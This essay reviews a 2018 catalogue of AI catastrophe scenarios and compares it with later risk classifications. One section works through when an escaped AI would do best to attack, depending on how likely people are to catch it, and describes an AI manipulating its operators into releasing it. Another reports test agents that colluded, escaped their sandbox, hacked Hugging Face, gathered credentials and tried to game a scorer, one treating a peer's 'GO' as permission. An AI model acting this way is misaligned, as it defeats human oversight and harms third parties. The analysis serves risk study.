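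Nuclear weapons are more dangerous because leaders may have only minutes to respond to a warning. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Turchin and Denkenberger fear that a faster, more automated system would leave no time for such a judgment, or that an AI planner would recommend a pre-emptive strike.

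Even a very reliable warning system will mostly give false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and that the system gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If it never misses a real attack, the chance that an alarm is real is about

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1 per cent.

AI might well make warnings more accurate, which is a good argument for using it. But if it cut false alarms by 90 per cent, about 91 per cent of the remaining alarms would still be false, and officers who had learned to trust the system might be less willing to doubt it. MINT Research cites a 2025 paper in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that people with too much data to check may approve everything. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use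 nuclear weapons. That helps, but a president who relies on an AI's account of the attack may have less control over the decision than he thinks.

### How much AI helps a beginner in the laboratory

In the article's biological scenario, someone uses narrow AI to design several dangerous viruses and releases them together. But someone still has to make the viruses, which takes laboratory skills that are hard to learn from text.

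*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that researchers use in gene therapy. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models of summer 2025 with the safety filters turned off.

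Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, or 5.2 per cent, compared with five of the 76 without it, or 6.6 per cent. This result doesn't rule out a benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent, and because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also reached 21 of 22 intermediate steps more often, but both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

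The trial is good evidence that AI did not turn beginners into competent virologists in 2025. It can't rule out a modest effect, which could matter if many people were trying, and it doesn't cover trained biologists, who are better at spotting a model's mistakes. The participants also had some advantages over a terrorist, since they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain their own materials. Hong and colleagues say their results shouldn't be used as a worst-case estimate, because newer models and automated laboratory equipment may help more. The article makes a similar point about machines that can print biological material without manual work, which would remove the step at which most of the participants failed.

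### An economy that no longer needs people

Narrow AI might also displace people without attacking them. An automated mine could sell ore to an automated factory that builds robots for the mine, and the two could keep trading with no human workers or customers. Turchin and Denkenberger take this idea of an "ascended economy" from the writer Scott Alexander. They suggest people might become something like an endangered species within about a century.

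Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to ecology, where they say the biggest threat to a species is losing its niche to competitors, not direct killing. The paper they cite doesn't support this very well. It concerns invasive species, and many of the worst invaders, such as rats and cats on islands, eat the native animals.

In another of the article's scenarios, people with a basic income and no useful work might turn to entertainment or drugs that AI has made irresistible, and stop having children. Humanity would probably take much longer than a century to die out this way. If each generation were half the size of the last and generations were 30 years apart, the generation born a hundred years from now would still be about a tenth as large as today's. People who resisted the entertainment would also have more children, and might pass on their habits.

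In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues made a fuller case that doesn't depend on addiction or falling birth rates. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. A government funded by workers' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI does the work, that reason weakens, and strikes and boycotts become much less effective. Losses in one area also make it harder to resist losses in another, since companies that no longer need workers can still use their wealth to influence laws.

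This fills a gap in the 2018 article, which doesn't explain why people would let an economy push them out. One objection is that people would still own the companies and could vote to tax them. Kulveit and colleagues would say that property and votes are only as secure as the institutions that enforce them. So the disagreement is largely about whether those institutions would keep protecting people they didn't need. The evidence from oil-dependent states is mixed. Saudi Arabia's rulers depend little on taxpayers and allow them little say, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The argument hasn't really been tested, because in 2026 governments and companies still need a great deal of human labour.

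An AI that served its users well might warn them where this was leading, but a warning wouldn't be enough if each company still gained by automating before its competitors did.

### Computer totalitarianism

Turchin and Denkenberger also consider a worldwide surveillance state. Narrow AI could help a nuclear superpower's secret service plan its moves and analyse data about whole populations, until the superpower could force other countries to unite under it. The superpower might justify this by promising to prevent terrorism and more dangerous AI.

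MINT Research summarizes a 2025 paper by Barez and colleagues on how AI might strengthen authoritarian rule within a country. AI can process huge amounts of data and make fast, automatic decisions that outsiders find hard to examine. Barez and colleagues add that democracies have often failed to uphold their usual legal limits when governments invoke security. These points support the article's claim that the technology suits mass surveillance, but conquering the world would require much more.

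A lasting dictatorship, however cruel, wouldn't meet the article's definition of a catastrophe, but Turchin and Denkenberger claim it could lead to one because such a society would be fragile and might collapse completely. Dictatorships have collapsed many times without ending civilization, but they had neighbours who could trade with the survivors or take them in, whereas a world state would have no neighbours.

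### The danger of having no AI

The opposite risk is that superintelligent AI doesn't arrive in time to prevent other disasters. Turchin and Denkenberger expect that thousands of people will eventually be able to engineer diseases, and they think only a powerful global control system could stop them all. A long delay, perhaps caused by fear of superintelligence, would therefore increase the other dangers.

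If those dangers carry a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, waiting twenty years adds about 2 percentage points of risk. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than that. At 1 per cent a year, the same delay would add about 18 points and would be much harder to justify.

This calculation treats the other risks as separate from AI, but the article lists AI's help to bioterrorists as one of them, so slowing AI down might reduce both kinds of risk. Vaccines, disease monitoring and checks on who buys synthetic DNA can also reduce the danger without superintelligence. Turchin and Denkenberger may be right that such measures can't stop every attacker, but they would have to show that the measures can't stop enough of them.

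### A young AI in a hurry

A young AI can do harm even before it escapes. In Lem's *Summa Technologiae*, an AI recommends a toothpaste and a baldness treatment that are harmful together. It was searching for the best way to do what people had asked, with no plan to hurt anyone. Tests of each product alone would have found nothing wrong, and testing combinations is much harder because even 1,000 products form 499,500 pairs.

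An AI that did want to escape could use its advice to do so. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that it might predict a disaster, real or invented, and say it could prevent it only if its operators released it. It might even provoke a nuclear war so that the operators would need its help. They could refuse to follow any advice they didn't understand, but then they would lose much of the benefit of asking.

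Turchin and Denkenberger expect an escaped AI to use simple and brutal methods because it would be short of both ability and time. An AI with more advanced technology could probably take over without killing anyone, so on their account a weaker AI may be more dangerous.

A deadline could change the AI's best plan. Suppose a brutal plan would succeed 30 per cent of the time if the AI acted now, while a better one would succeed 80 per cent of the time but needs ten weeks to prepare. If people have a 5 per cent chance of catching the AI each week, it stays free for ten weeks with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. The patient plan then succeeds about 48 per cent of the time, which still beats acting now. If the weekly chance of capture is 15 per cent, the patient plan succeeds only about 16 per cent of the time, and the AI does better to act at once. Searching harder for the AI could therefore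 provoke the attack the search was meant to prevent, unless it also made the brutal plan less likely to work.

The calculation leaves out Sotala's point that an attacker would still need electricity and spare parts afterwards. Turchin and Denkenberger partly accept this, since they suggest that the AI might enslave some people until it could build its own robots. An AI in this position might do better to cooperate with its owners, make itself useful and wait.

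### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in a "sandbox", an isolated virtual computer, and had to break into a program to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and some may have had no solution. Stuck agents began to leave messages for one another in a shared software store, found a way onto the internet and searched for help there. They broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and also took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

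METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, investigated with the research group Redwood Research and found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), and about 700 joined the attack.

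The agents were only trying to pass the test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI says most agents had already found the right answer by cheating but reasoned that the scorer would reject it. They were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

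Some of this resembles the article's young AI. The agents escaped confinement, and some began to collect passwords and access that the group might use later, much as the theory of convergent goals predicts. Limited resources also mattered. The agent that started the message board was running out of computing budget, so it passed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. Time pressure may have mattered too. One agent paused after reasoning that it shouldn't run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission.

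But the agents weren't improving themselves. They shared notes and methods but didn't retrain their own models or build better ones. They weren't seeking power over the world either, and Greenblatt says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Turchin and Denkenberger also thought that copies of an escaped AI might hunt it down, but in this incident hundreds of agents running the same model worked together. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Turchin and Denkenberger expected crude methods, but the agents combined several previously unknown security flaws. The incident therefore can't show whether a weak AI in a hurry would choose mass violence.

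The incident does show that an AI can break out of confinement before it can improve itself. In the article's timeline, escape comes after self-improvement has begun, so someone who followed that timeline would prepare for escape too late. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents involving agents at the major AI companies.

Ordinary precautions might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI says its monitoring system, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In later tests, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT made such behaviour over a hundred times less common. Both findings are OpenAI's own, and the outside investigators didn't check them. Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, and almost all their data came from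 one week, although agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May.

### How an AI that runs the world could stop

The last group of dangers begins after an AI has taken over. Besides halting while it changes its own code, Turchin and Denkenberger list many ways it might fail. A stray particle could corrupt its goal, as in Yampolskiy's matrix. A bug might appear only when two parts of the system interact in an unusual way. A virus-like program could develop inside the AI.

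Parts of the AI could also turn against it. An AI that had spread to other stars couldn't supervise its distant machines closely, since a message to even the nearest star takes more than four years to arrive. Those machines would need to make their own decisions, and their goals might slowly diverge from the central AI's. Smaller conflicts could occur nearby if the AI gave its subagents separate goals and they began to compete for resources.

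An AI able to take over the world would presumably keep backups and a safe mode for emergencies, but backups protect better against a fault in one machine than against a fault that every copy shares. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. A less centralized AI, made of several different systems, would be less vulnerable to a shared fault, but Turchin and Denkenberger point out that it would also be more likely to go to war with itself.

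Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI is unlikely to halt at a late stage. But a mature AI might run for a very long time, and even a tiny yearly risk would add up, as it would in a long armed truce. The AI might become more reliable with time, or each improvement might bring new bugs, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

Reward hacking is another possible cause of a halt. Turchin and Denkenberger add that an AI that hacked its reward might instead keep building memory to store an ever larger reward, which could be worse for everyone nearby. In present systems, failing to stop has been a bigger problem than halting. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also tried to get a reward by cheating, but they became more active. OpenAI found that they rarely gave up even when a task looked impossible, and it now trains its models to stop safely in such cases.

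### What Turing's theorem proves

Turchin and Denkenberger support their worry about halting with a result from the mathematician Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. No single method can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.

The proof uses the same trick as Moser and colleagues' result about testing improvements. If such a method existed, someone could write a program that applies the method to itself and then does the opposite of what the method predicts, so it would be wrong about that program.

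The authors conclude from this that nobody can predict whether or when an AI will halt, but that doesn't follow. The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can often prove what a particular program will do. For example, they can prove that a program that only counts to ten will stop. Designers can also make a program easy to analyse, for example by giving every task a time limit.

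Real computers also have finite memories, which makes the question answerable in principle. A machine with three bits of memory and no outside input has only eight possible states, so within eight steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat forever. This doesn't help in practice with large machines, since 300 bits already have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. That difficulty, which the authors also discuss, comes from the enormous amount of checking and doesn't depend on Turing's result.

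The theorem also concerns a different event from the one they fear. A program stuck in an endless loop never halts in Turing's sense but would be useless for running a power grid, and a healthy control system should never halt either. Engineers often deal with both unwanted halts and endless loops by using a watchdog, a separate device that restarts a computer if it stops sending a regular signal. The watchdog doesn't have to predict anything, but it wouldn't detect an AI that kept sending the signal while neglecting its work, and it might not be able to restart one that had stopped for a reason of its own.

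### Losing a reason to act

The article calls such reasons "philosophical landmines", ideas that could make an AI halt, loop or become dangerous. An AI might notice that no fact about the world proves that it ought to pursue its goal, decide that the goal is arbitrary, and stop. It might doubt that it exists. Or it might conclude that it is in a computer simulation and focus on whoever runs the simulation.

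The argument about arbitrary goals is weak. An AI doesn't need to prove that its goal is correct to act on it. A chess program keeps playing without proof that winning matters, and people who believe morality has no foundation still pursue goals. The danger is greater for an AI whose designers have told it to work out what its goal should be, because it might find no answer.

A more technical problem could arise if the universe already contains an infinite amount of happiness. Adding one more happy person would leave the total infinite, so an AI that tries to maximize the total would have no reason to prefer one action to another. Giving less weight to the distant future might fix this. If each year brings 1 unit of value and counts 1 per cent less than the year before, the total over all time is 1 / 0.01 = 100. An extra unit now raises the total to 101, which gives the AI a reason to add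 it. But the AI would then give very little weight to anyone who lived a thousand years later.

Results in mathematical logic limit what a formal system can prove about its own reliability, so an AI that required complete proof that a successor was safe before building it might never build one. It could accept strong evidence instead, as people do. Most of these landmines threaten an AI that insists on certainty or adds up infinite totals, and designers could avoid both. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that there may be harder problems that people can't imagine, which is possible but doesn't identify a problem for designers to solve.

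### Why stopping would be dangerous

If an AI stopped working today, its users would be annoyed and go back to older methods. The danger comes from depending on it. An AI that ran the world might control food production, medical implants and the defences against other AIs, and all of these could fail together if it stopped. Some machines might keep running without supervision, such as military drones that continued to follow their last orders.

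Greater reliability could make this worse. People who have a power cut every month keep candles and know how to cook without electricity, but people who have never had one may not. After several generations without a failure, the old skills and equipment might both be gone.

The same dependence makes malware dangerous long before any AI rules the world, so some preparations would help at both stages. The article cites a 2016 paper that Denkenberger co-wrote on how to feed everyone if industry stopped working. Food stocks, manual controls and people who know how to use them would be useful whether a virus, a bug or a philosophical crisis shut the machines down. A government could start these preparations now without deciding which cause is most likely.

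## Comparison with later classifications

None of the main later classifications kept the 2018 table's rows for how powerful an AI has become, though several have something like its columns for whose action or failure causes the catastrophe. Later authors mostly considered whose behaviour would have to change when they sorted AI risks. Food stocks and manual controls would help after many kinds of disaster, but most precautions depend on the cause, and a government needs to know whose behaviour a law should change.

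### Who is accountable

In *TASRA*, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell sort harms by whose actions led to them, whether those people acted together, and whether they acted deliberately. This gives six types:

1. Nobody in particular is responsible, because the harm comes from the combined effect of many people's systems.
2. A system has a bigger effect than its makers expected. For example, a company generates hate speech to test its moderation filter, and the text leaks onto the internet.
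3. The makers want a big effect, but it turns out worse than they expected. An email assistant learns that people accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous, and they slowly stop trusting one another.
4. The makers are indifferent to the harm because the product is profitable.
5. Criminals use the technology as a weapon, perhaps by loading delivery drones with explosives.
6. States use it as a weapon.

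Critch and Russell illustrate the first type with a story called the "Production Web". Companies adopt software that assists managers, and it soon does most of the managers' work. Another program does the engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Firms that keep people in important jobs can't match their competitors' prices, so they either automate or fail. Eventually the automated companies in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing can get everything they need by trading with one another.

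Most people live better at first, because goods are cheap and laid-off workers get generous payments. But auditors can't follow the companies' decisions, and by the time everyone agrees that the companies no longer serve people, they can't live without them. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. People then have to decide together when to shut the companies down, knowing that this could cause a famine.

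This account is much fuller than the few sentences Turchin and Denkenberger gave their automated economy, because it explains why each step would look sensible at the time. It is still speculative, though, and requires every government to fail to tax, break up or close the companies while that would still be fairly easy.

Critch and Russell used the logic of a fault tree to make their scheme cover every case. If the branches at each fork cover all the possibilities, so do the end points. They admit that this is easy to achieve and may be useless, since sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. Turchin and Denkenberger had the harder aim of listing the scenarios themselves, not just categories for them.

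*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that TASRA doesn't account for how many people, if any, help cause the catastrophe, and doesn't explicitly consider the death of everyone. Under TASRA, a leak of hate speech and the extinction of humanity could therefore be the same type of event.

### From four causes to three headings

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, divides the sources of catastrophe into malicious use (intentional causes), an AI race (environmental or structural), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). It cites Yampolskiy's taxonomy, and its four categories are essentially the four columns of his matrix without the division into before and after deployment.

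Hendrycks and colleagues redefined Yampolskiy's category of environmental causes, which included cosmic rays and alien signals, as the competition that pushes people to use unsafe AI. This makes the category more useful, because governments can regulate competition.

The four sources can all contribute to one disaster. A race might lead a company to shorten its tests, a tired employee might then miss a fault, and the AI might escape. Removing any one of these causes could prevent the disaster, so the categories are more useful for finding places to intervene than for counting risks. Hendrycks and colleagues also count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, while the 2018 article's narrower definition excludes it.

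Official documents now tend to use shorter lists. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, groups risks under three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four systemic risks, according to Chin: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Leading AI companies generally test for similar capabilities under their safety frameworks. Chin also describes a Chinese framework that separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its applications.

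The companies' lists are short partly because they cover things a company can test. A company can check whether its model helps people make a weapon, but no test of one model would show whether the economy will stop needing people. Chin adds that restricting the models is a hard way to prevent a gradual loss of control, because the general abilities that cause it are also what customers want. Most prevention would have to come later, through how society uses AI and supports people who lose their jobs.

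### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, and accumulative ones. In Chin's summary, accumulative risks are smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. For example, a country today might recover from a long power cut because its hospitals have spare staff and people trust official advice. After years of ransomware, unemployment and fake news, it might not recover from the same power cut, and an investigator who looked only at the power cut would miss the earlier causes.

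*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the same division for systemic risks. Its accumulative risks include mass unemployment, concentration of power and "enfeeblement". The 2018 article sets aside unemployment and the distortion of human values, but on Kasirzadeh's view both could belong in a study of catastrophe because of what they might later lead to.

The line between sudden and gradual isn't always clear. Chin uses the flash crash of 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control because the switch to automated trading had taken years, even though share prices fell within minutes. Whether the crash counts as sudden depends on whether one means the harm or its cause. The smile maximizer's date in the 2018 table is unclear for the same reason.

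### A database of 1,725 entries

The largest of these schemes is *The AI risk repository*, a database by Peter Slattery and colleagues, several of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 entries from 74 documents. The researchers classified most of the entries in two ways. One classification records whether people or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. The other has seven domains, such as misinformation and misuse by malicious actors, divided into 24 subdomains.

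The total of 1,725 counts every category and subcategory in the 74 documents, and many of them overlap, so there are far fewer different dangers. The coverage figures are more informative. On average, a document covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains. Only 7 per cent of the documents include risks from several AIs interacting, though the 2018 table had a column for interacting agents.

About 62 per cent of the entries concern AI after deployment, and only 13 per cent concern earlier stages. Slattery and colleagues say this may cause people to overlook threats that arise during development. The Hugging Face break-in, which began in OpenAI's tests, suggests that this concern is justified.

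The database doesn't record how likely or severe the risks are, or how they affect one another. Its developers also haven't tested whether independent users would classify the same risk in the same way.

### Three scenarios in seven schemes

The next table classifies three of Turchin and Denkenberger's scenarios under each scheme: ransomware that pays for its own improvement, an automated economy that displaces people, and a war between two benevolent AIs. Most placements are judgement calls, because few of the sources discuss these exact cases.

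| Scheme | Self-funding ransomware | Economy without people | War between benevolent AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yampolskiy (2015)** | On purpose, before deployment | No good place; closest is environment, after deployment | Environment or the AI itself, after deployment |
| **Turchin and Denkenberger (2018)** | Robotic brains; AI's errors and bugs | Robotic brains; interaction of agents | Singleton AI; interaction of agents |
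| ***TASRA*** | Criminal weapon | Nobody in particular responsible | Nobody in particular responsible, or worse than expected |
| **Hendrycks and colleagues** | Malicious use | AI race | AI race or rogue AIs |
| **Kasirzadeh** | Accumulative | Accumulative | Decisive |
| ***The AI risk repository*** | People, on purpose, after deployment; cyberattacks | Cause unclear, not on purpose, after deployment; devaluation of human effort | AI, after deployment; multi-agent risks |
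| **International AI Safety Report** | Malicious use | Systemic risks | Systemic risks or malfunctions |

Most of the schemes treat the ransomware as a crime, which directs attention to the people the police could arrest. Turchin and Denkenberger list it among an AI's errors and bugs, although the program does what its makers wanted. Their placement obscures the criminals' role but draws attention to the program's independence, which the label "malicious use" does not convey. If the ransomware controls its own money, it might keep paying for improvements after the gang is in prison.

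Similar labels can also have different meanings. Yampolskiy's matrix places the ransomware before deployment because its creators designed it to be dangerous, while the repository places it after deployment because the harm occurs then.

The economy without people has no culprit, so it fits badly into Yampolskiy's matrix. Critch and Russell criticize him for assuming that an AI's creators share one intention, when different people may have built many systems for different purposes. Placing the scenario under "AI race" explains why companies automate, but it suggests that the danger would disappear if the race ended, even though a monopoly could also replace its workers with machines to save money.

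The war between benevolent AIs is the hardest to classify. Neither AI is malicious, and both may work as their makers intended, so checking each one separately might not reveal the danger. The 2018 table's column for interacting agents and the repository's subdomain for multi-agent risks both place the risk in the interaction between AIs. But the table lists only a cold war between two AIs, so someone who read it without the text wouldn't learn that even benevolent AIs might go to war. Kasirzadeh's division treats the war as a disaster that could be sudden, but groups it with an ordinary AI takeover, which would need different remedies.

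Only the 2018 table puts the three scenarios in chronological order, with the ransomware and the automated economy decades before the war. The dates look doubtful now, but even a rough order could help a government decide what to work on first.

### Priority and influence

Turchin and Denkenberger published several of these ideas years before later authors did, but that doesn't show that anyone got the ideas from them.

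Yampolskiy's matrix had a much clearer influence. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it for their four causes, Slattery and colleagues adapted it for their database, and Critch and Russell discuss its weaknesses. The matrix appeared before the 2018 table and was easier to reuse because it had eight cells instead of 80.

The 2018 article had less effect on these works. Chin describes its two axes in one sentence of a literature review, next to Yampolskiy's, but uses seven dimensions of his own. Critch and Russell don't cite it. Turchin and Denkenberger had cited a 2017 paper by Critch as an example of the view that AIs will negotiate well and merge, and *TASRA* lists the same paper in its references.

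*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) is a history of research on existential risk from AI, mainly about Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the machine-learning researchers who came after them. It mentions neither Turchin nor Denkenberger in its text or 82 notes. But it also leaves out Yampolskiy, Sotala, and Barrett and Baum, so the omission probably reflects the low standing of classifications in general more than anything about Turchin and Denkenberger's.

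The automated economy is one idea that reappeared without evidence of borrowing. Turchin and Denkenberger credited it to Scott Alexander. Critch and Russell's Production Web is very similar and also has companies that trade in a closed loop, but they cite neither Alexander nor the 2018 article. They could easily have thought of it themselves. People who worry about the same technology often start from the same events. The flash crash, for example, appears in TASRA, in Chin's paper and in Turchin and Denkenberger's chapter, each time to illustrate a different danger.

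Burden and colleagues describe a growing interest in dangers other than misaligned AI, including deliberate misuse and nuclear instability. Turchin and Denkenberger's 2018 article covers both, but it was not the first to discuss misuse, since the source Burden and colleagues cite for it dates from 2016.

Turchin may have had some indirect influence on Hendrycks and colleagues through Yampolskiy, who cited Turchin's 2015 map for several dangers. But they reused only the four causes from Yampolskiy's matrix, and Turchin's map was organized by stages.

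### Lem, the Strugatskys and the Soviet Union

The article's references show the size of the Russian and East European contribution. Of more than 100 entries, nine are by Yudkowsky, alone or with a co-author, seven are by Bostrom, three are by Lem, two are by the Strugatsky brothers, and one is by the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev. Turchin and Denkenberger use Kardashev's levels of advanced civilizations to describe an AI that has spread into space.

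Turchin and Denkenberger use fiction as part of their argument. They cite *Return from the Stars*, Lem's novel about a society that has medically removed aggression, when they suggest that some unpleasant human qualities may be worth keeping. They cite *The Invincible*, in which abandoned machines evolve into a deadly swarm, to illustrate what robots might do after the AI that controls them halts. They take the idea of entertainment so intense that it resembles direct brain stimulation from the Strugatskys' *The Final Circle of Paradise*. They also use Lem's story of the toothpaste and the baldness treatment, and the Strugatskys' idea of a power that does people incomprehensible good against their will.

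In most of these disasters, something powerful improves people, amuses them or carries on without them, but does not hate them. The Soviet example in the chapter on military AI fits this pattern because it concerns a state that armed itself in the name of human happiness. Turchin turned 18 in the year the Soviet Union dissolved, and his interest in benevolent disasters might be connected with that experience.

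But English-language writers had the same worry. In 1947, the American author Jack Williamson published "With Folded Hands", a story about robots that protect people so thoroughly that life becomes unbearable. Yudkowsky's smile maximizer is also a well-meant project. Turchin and Denkenberger cited George Orwell to illustrate a totalitarian world government.

Sergey Markov's advice on testing chess programs and the cautionary example of Shchedrovitsky's school also came from Russian sources. The most important Russian contribution was probably the idea that a successful AI might simply stop, which Turchin took from a Russian-language blog. It is one of the ideas that later classifications have used least.

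The framework comes from English-language work by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Torres. Some of the practical material, such as how to feed people if industry stops, comes from Denkenberger's research. Without the Russian and Polish sources, the table would have much the same rows and columns, but the article would describe fewer well-meaning AIs and might not discuss halting.

Work available only in Russian has had little chance to enter these later comparisons. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents in languages other than English because they lacked the resources to retrieve and translate them. Their figures on which risks are neglected therefore cover only the English-language literature.

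### Are long lists worth having?

The practical case for a long list is that short ones miss things. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) recommends that companies avoid relying on a single taxonomy, because any one of them will most likely omit some risks. The repository's figures support this. If every document covered a random third of the 24 subdomains, five documents would together miss about

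(2/3)⁵ ≈ 13 per cent

of them. But authors don't choose at random. They tend to cover the same popular subjects, and only 7 per cent include interactions among AIs. The chance that at least one of five randomly chosen documents covers this danger is only about 1 − 0.93⁵, or 30 per cent. Someone has to look for unpopular risks on purpose, which is what Turchin and Denkenberger tried to do.

They also have a more theoretical argument from Bayesian reasoning, the standard method for revising probabilities as evidence arrives. Evidence can't raise the probability of an explanation that nobody has considered. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a self-funding AI virus caused a series of power failures. She then finds payment records that would be 100 times as likely if the virus were real, which raises the probability to about 50 per cent. An investigator with the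 same records who had never thought of such a virus would keep choosing between sabotage and bad maintenance.

Critics could answer that attention is limited. Burden and colleagues estimated in 2023 that only hundreds of people worked on existential safety. If 300 people split evenly among 50 scenarios, each scenario would get six. Most would be working on improbable dangers, and the serious ones would have too few people.

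This is a good argument against treating every entry equally, but nobody has to do that. One person could spend a day on each of the 50 scenarios and finish in ten working weeks. If that revealed one serious risk that everyone else had missed, the time would be well spent.

Strange entries may hurt a list's reputation more than they waste its users' time. The 2018 article includes an attack by an alien AI and "Roko's Basilisk", the idea that a future AI might torture people who didn't do enough to create it. Turchin and Denkenberger say that the second can't happen unless many people take it seriously. An official who saw these items beside ransomware might dismiss the ransomware as well. Leaving out everything that sounds strange would also be a mistake, since a swarm of AI agents breaking into another company to cheat on a test would have sounded strange in 2018. Turchin and Denkenberger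 could have put the most speculative items in an appendix and explained what evidence would make them more credible.

The lack of probabilities is harder to excuse. A list that doesn't distinguish a one-in-ten danger from a one-in-a-billion danger is very little help in setting a budget. Narrower studies have sometimes estimated a probability. Burden and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Joe Carlsmith that followed one argument about power-seeking AI step by step and put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent.

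Precise probabilities would be misleading. A survey that Burden and colleagues also cite found that prominent researchers disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely, and that most were very unsure of their own estimates. But Turchin and Denkenberger had already designed a colour scale for risks that cannot be estimated precisely, and they could have used it to give each of the table's 26 scenarios a colour. Other researchers could then have disputed the colours they thought were wrong.
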